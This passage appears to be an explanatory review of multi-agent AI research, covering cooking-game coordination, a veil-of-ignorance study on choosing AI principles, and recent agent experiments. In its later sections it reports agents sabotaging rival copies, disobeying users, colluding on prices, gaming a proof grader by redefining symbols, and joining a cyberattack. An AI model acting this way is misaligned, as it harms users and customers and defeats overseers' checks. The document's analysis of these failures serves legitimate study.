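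Most of these agents had also trained in the kitchens where they later played with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchen and the partner together, which Everett's 2021 paper on diversity had studied separately. Their agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on what the other cook does. It then played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods, although Fictitious Co-Play had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

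Training a neural network for the game may no longer be the best approach. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that would play the game well with unfamiliar partners. The models could test and revise their programs only through self-play, which makes ordinary learners inflexible. On a harder version of Overcooked, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 130 to 218 points together, depending on the kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play agents from separate runs averaged 1 to 46.

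No people took part in that test, and programs written by the same model may share habits that a person doesn't have. Chirra and colleagues call success in such tests necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. Scores among programs can also overstate how well agents will work with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people, and scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI players because participants varied in their experience of the game.

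### Advising a group

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), on which Everett is sixth of seven authors, tested an AI planner that helped people cooperate without being a player itself. Groups of 16 people played a social dilemma for real money. In each round, a player could pay 0.05 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.1. The planner, which had learned from simulated players, then suggested links to make or break, and people could accept or reject its advice. About 70 per cent of players cooperated at the start. By the fifteenth round, the rate was 77.7 per cent with the planner, compared with 42.8 per cent in fixed networks, 57.0 per cent with random suggestions and 61.2 per cent with a rule that grouped cooperators together. The planner moved people who refused to cooperate into small neighbourhoods made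 up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them. The researchers wrote a simple rule that copied this strategy, and it worked about as well as the planner.

### Choosing a principle for an AI

The researchers decided what counted as success in the cooking and network games, but *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023, with Everett third of eight authors) let participants decide what an AI should aim for. Making a better cooking partner mainly solves what the 2020 agenda calls a horizontal problem, because the partner earns more of a reward that somebody has already chosen. Choosing whose interests an assistant should put first is a question about its values, and so about alignment.

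The method comes from Rawls, who predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance, not knowing their own place in society, would prioritise the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total welfare.

Suppose an assistant can add 8 trees to the harvests of a group's poorest members or 20 to those of its richest, because the rich have denser fields. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four members can expect 2 extra trees from the first policy and 5 from the second. A selfish person who is indifferent to risk would therefore choose the second. Choosing the first suggests that a person is cautious about ending up among the poorest or cares about fairness.

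In the experiments, each participant joined a group of four tree harvesters with unequal fields and earned a bonus for each tree. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant to follow. Under the prioritarian principle, it would collect trees for the players who started the round worst off. The other principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", favoured players with dense fields. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while the others learned it only afterwards. The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five studies and analysed data from 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test.

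| Study | Recruits | Version | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritarian principle (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in text and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | A game that participants played themselves | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

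The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't. If half the control group chose the prioritarian principle, their odds would be 1, and an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of people behind the veil chose it. The two large studies, which the researchers registered in advance, give the most reliable estimates. The figures of 9.3 and 4.5 come from small samples and have very wide intervals.

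In Study 5, participants still saw charts of who would get what, but no verbal descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle put into words before the veil prompts much moral reasoning. The effect therefore depends on presentation, which matters for anyone who wants to use the method to set rules for a real system.

#### Did people keep their choice?

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. For some participants, the original principle had helped them before but would not help them in the new field. Among these participants, those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their principle in the first three studies, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. The researchers found no significant difference in Studies 4 and 5.

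This loyalty was mostly to the prioritarian principle. In study 2, 66 per cent of people who had chosen it behind the veil kept it when it no longer helped them, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. Among those who had chosen to maximise, 29 per cent behind the veil and 33 per cent in the control group kept their choice. Many people in the control group may have picked the principle that helped them, so it isn't surprising that they switched when it stopped helping. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up no money by staying loyal, and some might have chosen differently with a real bonus at stake.

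#### Fairness or fear of risk?

The researchers asked people to explain their choice and recorded whether they mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and 2.5 per cent or less for political views. Even in study 4, where the only other beneficiaries were bots, they accounted for 29.8 per cent and attitudes to risk for 8.9 per cent.

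These figures count against the idea that people help the worst-off only because they might turn out to be the worst-off themselves. But they don't show that thinking about fairness caused the choice, because participants gave their reasons afterwards, and "it seemed fair" is a natural way to justify helping the disadvantaged. In study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group but were not significantly more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. So fairness reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

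#### How far the results reach

All participants lived in the United Kingdom and joined through the recruitment website Prolific. Weidinger and colleagues call for research in other cultures, but note that earlier experiments with the veil gave fairly similar results across countries. They also want to test the method in realistic settings such as healthcare, and in cases where one member of the group owns the AI.

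A choice between two principles can't show what people would most like an AI to do. In earlier laboratory work by Frohlich and colleagues, people supported mixed rules that guarantee everyone a minimum and then raise the total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering participants such rules in future, as well as the option of helping everyone equally. They also cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, which found that people reasoning behind the veil tend to favour the greater good, so the veil may not always lead people to put the worst-off first.

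The other three "people" in each group were always bots, although only participants in study 4 knew this. In the playable version, the AI assistant followed one of four pre-set paths for each principle, and no one trained an AI on the principle that participants had chosen. The experiments therefore address how people might choose an AI's values, but not how to build a system that reliably acts on them. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence about what people choose can inform the debate over which values are right, but can't settle it.

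## Do small multi-agent games tell us how to align real AI systems?

Small games are useful for studying how incentives and rules affect a group of agents. They are much less useful for working out how to give an AI system the right goals, and today's AI agents may behave quite differently from the small networks in Everett's experiments. Critics also worry that research on cooperation could do harm. These objections apply to multi-agent research in general, not just to Everett's papers.

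### Cooperation without the right goals

In most of Everett's games, the experimenters only want an agent to score points. Training a real assistant is harder because a company has to reward something it can measure, such as users' ratings, and an assistant can earn high ratings by flattering people. This problem can't arise in a game where the score is the goal, so cooperation in such a game doesn't show that an agent would have the goals its makers intended. The veil study is closer to the problem, but it covers only which goal people think an AI should have.

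Alignment isn't enough either when agents act for different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that capable agents can produce disastrous results even if each is aligned with its own principal and the agents' objectives are very similar. Its many authors include Hughes, Leibo and Larson, who also co-wrote the 2020 agenda.

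The traveller's dilemma, a game theory puzzle, shows how this can happen. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players score that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number scores that number plus 2, and the other scores it minus 2. The players' scores never differ by more than 4, so their interests are almost the same, and both would do well by naming 100. But naming 99 against 100 scores 101, naming 98 against 99 scores 100, and so on down. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to name 2, which gives them 2 points each instead of 100. Two agents, each perfectly aligned with the person it represents, could reason their way to this result even though both people would hate it. They might also stop reasoning much earlier, so the example shows only that alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

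Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give another reason to study groups in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could coordinate three others that search for news, extract figures from company filings and analyse trends. None of the four could write the report alone, so testing each one separately would miss what the network can do.

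Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market in which agents trade services. An agent might have to put down a deposit before doing risky work, and lose it if it behaved badly. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a higher fee, because the text makes the database less useful to everyone else. These rules are institutions in the 2020 agenda's sense, and the supply-chain experiment is a small version of the same kind of design problem. But the proposal also requires every agent in the market to be individually aligned, so it supports studying groups as well as single systems.

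Researchers disagree about how much new work the group problem needs. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch argues that aligning one system with one person is not enough to prevent disasters on the scale of human extinction. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that existing institutions could do much of the remaining work, with firms and governments using aligned systems and AI agents representing people in markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society better able to survive. He thinks AI systems must also be transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

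Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on this dispute. Three copies of a Claude model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, and at first none of them knew about the others. They soon sabotaged one another by disabling accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguising their own code as a rival's. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

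Each agent was following its instructions, so this looks like a case of obedient agents harming one another. But the agents were arguably badly aligned too, because it's hard to believe a sensible user would have wanted malware. The high truce rate also partly supports Christiano, because Mythos 5 made peace without any new institution. The Anthropic researchers are more cautious, noting that some of their strongest models locked the others out before making peace. The researchers conclude that neither intelligence nor individual alignment automatically produces coordination.

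Some agents also disobeyed their users to make peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the agents whose languages lost then abandoned their users' instructions. At most one user could have got what they asked for anyway, but the agents decided among themselves how to settle the conflict.

### From small networks to language models

Many newer agents run on language models, unlike the small networks in Everett's games. These models have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can talk, write code and take on tasks they have never practised. Results from small games could still apply to them where the payoffs matter more than the kind of agent. If defecting always gives a higher payoff, a small network and a language model both have a reason to defect. Results that depend on how agents learn are less likely to apply. D3C's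 agents, for example, adjust their rewards through thousands of small trials, and a language model carrying out a single task does nothing similar.

Some of Anthropic's other results look like those from small multi-agent games. When agents shared a job queue with limited capacity, each could try to get ahead by sending requests more often, the same structure as in HarvestPatch, the apple-picking game. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Claude agents also ended up defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they could talk to each other.

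Agents also found it hard to work out whom to trust. In one test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four informants, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5. The crewmates in *Hidden Agenda* had a similar problem with the impostor.

The older games were less useful for predicting the problems that arise when many agents are copies of the same language model. In the Overcooked research, copies worked well with each other and badly with strangers. Anthropic found that copies can also get in each other's way. When 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copies all defected at once. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI groups can have an advantage over human ones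 when their members are copies, because their goals clash less. That may be right, but copies are also likely to make the same mistake together. Anthropic's researchers expect agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

Discussion can cause problems that a game without language can't reproduce. Anthropic gave each member of a four-agent group some of the facts needed to choose between two options. The facts they had in common favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

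### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind saw a different kind of failure when they asked 100 agents to work together on proving 71 mathematical conjectures. They describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026. They wanted to study collaboration and had not planned to test for cheating. The agents ran on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library that automatically published every accepted proof. The first agent to solve a problem got the credit, and the problem then closed to the others. The instructions forbade cheating.

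According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the group solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. One agent then discovered that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a problem. A student could "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5 the same way by declaring that "=" means "is less than". The fake proofs appeared in the library, and other agents copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

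| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Checked the fake proofs, warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rules |
| Converts | 5% | Refused to cheat at first, then joined in |

The researchers attribute the spread partly to incentives, writing that "a cohort of agents adopted the exploit in response to competitive pressure" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). This pressure had already appeared in small games. An honest agent facing a shrinking supply of problems is in much the same position as a restrained player in HarvestPatch, whose restraint mostly leaves more for greedier players.

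But no player in HarvestPatch can change how the game counts apples. The Gemini agents attacked the scoring itself, which was a failure of alignment as well as cooperation. The researchers wanted proofs, but the cheating agents gave them files that merely passed a check. A shared library meant for spreading good ideas made the problem worse by also spreading the trick.

Nothing in Everett's games suggested that so many agents would object, either. One agent confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and reported the bug. An agent trained only to collect points would have had no reason to do this. The explicit ban on cheating may have encouraged the whistleblowers. At least one agent also guessed that the problems were a test of alignment, and agents may behave better when they suspect a test.

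The objectors didn't save the remaining problems. They sent complaints to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring, and most of the other agents never noticed the cheating. Other groups may have no objectors. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that used one another's methods to carry out a cyberattack. It says there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

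The older experiments deserve little credit for the patterns they share with these newer ones. Anyone familiar with the Prisoner's Dilemma could have predicted that selfish agents would overuse a shared queue, without training any. The Anthropic and DeepMind experiments also weren't designed to check findings specific to Everett's papers, such as whether agents reciprocate more when helping requires a sacrifice. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. They also recommend trying "peer incentivisation", in which agents reward one another, with the most advanced models. D3C is a related method, so such a trial would be a much better test of whether D3C's results carry over.

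### Could better cooperation do harm?

Even if the lessons of small games apply to real AI systems, they may not make AI safer. In his 2020 assessment, Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for how much it helps prevent extinction-level disasters. He gave interpretability research, which tries to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people, 8 out of 10. He thought multi-agent learning would most likely be used to help companies deploy large fleets of fast-moving machines. He saw the most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent destructive conflicts. But machines that cooperate very well with each other might gradually exclude people.

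Critch calls his scores entirely subjective, and they apply to whole fields rather than individual papers. He gave multi-agent learning a higher score, 6 out of 10, for educational value, because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. D3C fits his description of the more promising work fairly closely. The Overcooked studies with people have more in common with human-robot interaction, which he gave a 6 for helpfulness. The veil study is closer to research on collective decisions, which he gave a 7. He gave preference learning, a central part of alignment research, only a 1, so his low opinion of multi-agent learning doesn't mean he thought researchers should work on alignment instead.

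Some evidence suggests that coordination makes agents more capable. Anthropic asked 45 agents running on Mythos Preview to work together to find security flaws in 15 software projects, and they found 266. Agents working independently found 21. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of coordination because the coordinated group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they did about equally well for the amount of text processed. Coordinated agents can help attackers as well as defenders who want to repair software.

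Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards 10, because a seller that charges slightly less can take the others' customers. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no direct way to talk, they watched a public list of prices and matched each other's prices to the penny.

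The earlier reasoning about repeated games shows why collusion can be profitable. Suppose n sellers split a profit M equally in every round, and a unit of profit in the next round is worth d now. Each seller's share is worth (M/n)/(1 − d) in total. A seller that undercuts the others might take all of M once, then earn nothing after they cut their own prices. Colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting when d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Collusion solves the sellers' social dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices.

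In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues warned about collusion between pricing programs. They added that understanding a partner's needs can reveal weaknesses to exploit, and that an agent able to make credible promises can probably make credible threats. They still hypothesized that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall.

Dafoe and colleagues first argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. But the harm can also be larger than the benefit. Suppose five customers value a product at 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12, and it costs 10 to supply. At a price of 10, all five buy it and gain 30 in total. If the sellers agree to charge 16, only three customers buy it. The sellers gain 18, but the customers' total gain falls by 24, to 6. Dafoe and colleagues could reply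 that the customers should have skilled agents too, and might then bargain as a group. The argument therefore depends on how widely people share the new skills.

They also argue that improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as the balance between two chess players changes little if both train. This requires both sides to improve about equally, and Hammond and colleagues worry that people with more powerful agents will be able to exploit everyone else. Equal skill doesn't guarantee peace either. The Claude agents that fought over the Python program were copies with the same abilities, but many of their conflicts ended by force. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that deterrence can restrain destructive skills, and point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction. But one period of history is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when a single failure could be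 catastrophic.

The final argument is that larger cooperative groups tend to outcompete smaller parasitic ones, as the shift from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to cities and states suggests. But a group can outcompete others without making everyone better off, as some states did when they grew by conquest. If the largest cooperative groups of the future consist mainly of machines, the same trend would support Critch's fear that machines will displace people.

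Dafoe and colleagues treat the question as open and ask which skills favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest simple communication as one candidate, since an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. This protects the listener but not outsiders, as the price-fixing agents showed. Public communication may help more. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers note that the channels used to spread the cheating also let other agents discover and expose it.

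### Funding for realistic tests

The funding call that Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others launched in June 2026 could help fill some of these gaps. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, secure infrastructure for agents, and methods of oversight. The testbeds could include virtual marketplaces and simulated work across several organisations. These would be much closer to real deployments than games set in a kitchen or an apple orchard, and researchers could still repeat an experiment and change one rule at a time.

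The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists "Distributional AGI Safety" and "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" among the three papers that inspired it. Grants are for up to $1 million and last one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce decisions in the autumn. One criterion favours problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, which partly addresses Critch's worry about helping companies deploy more machines.
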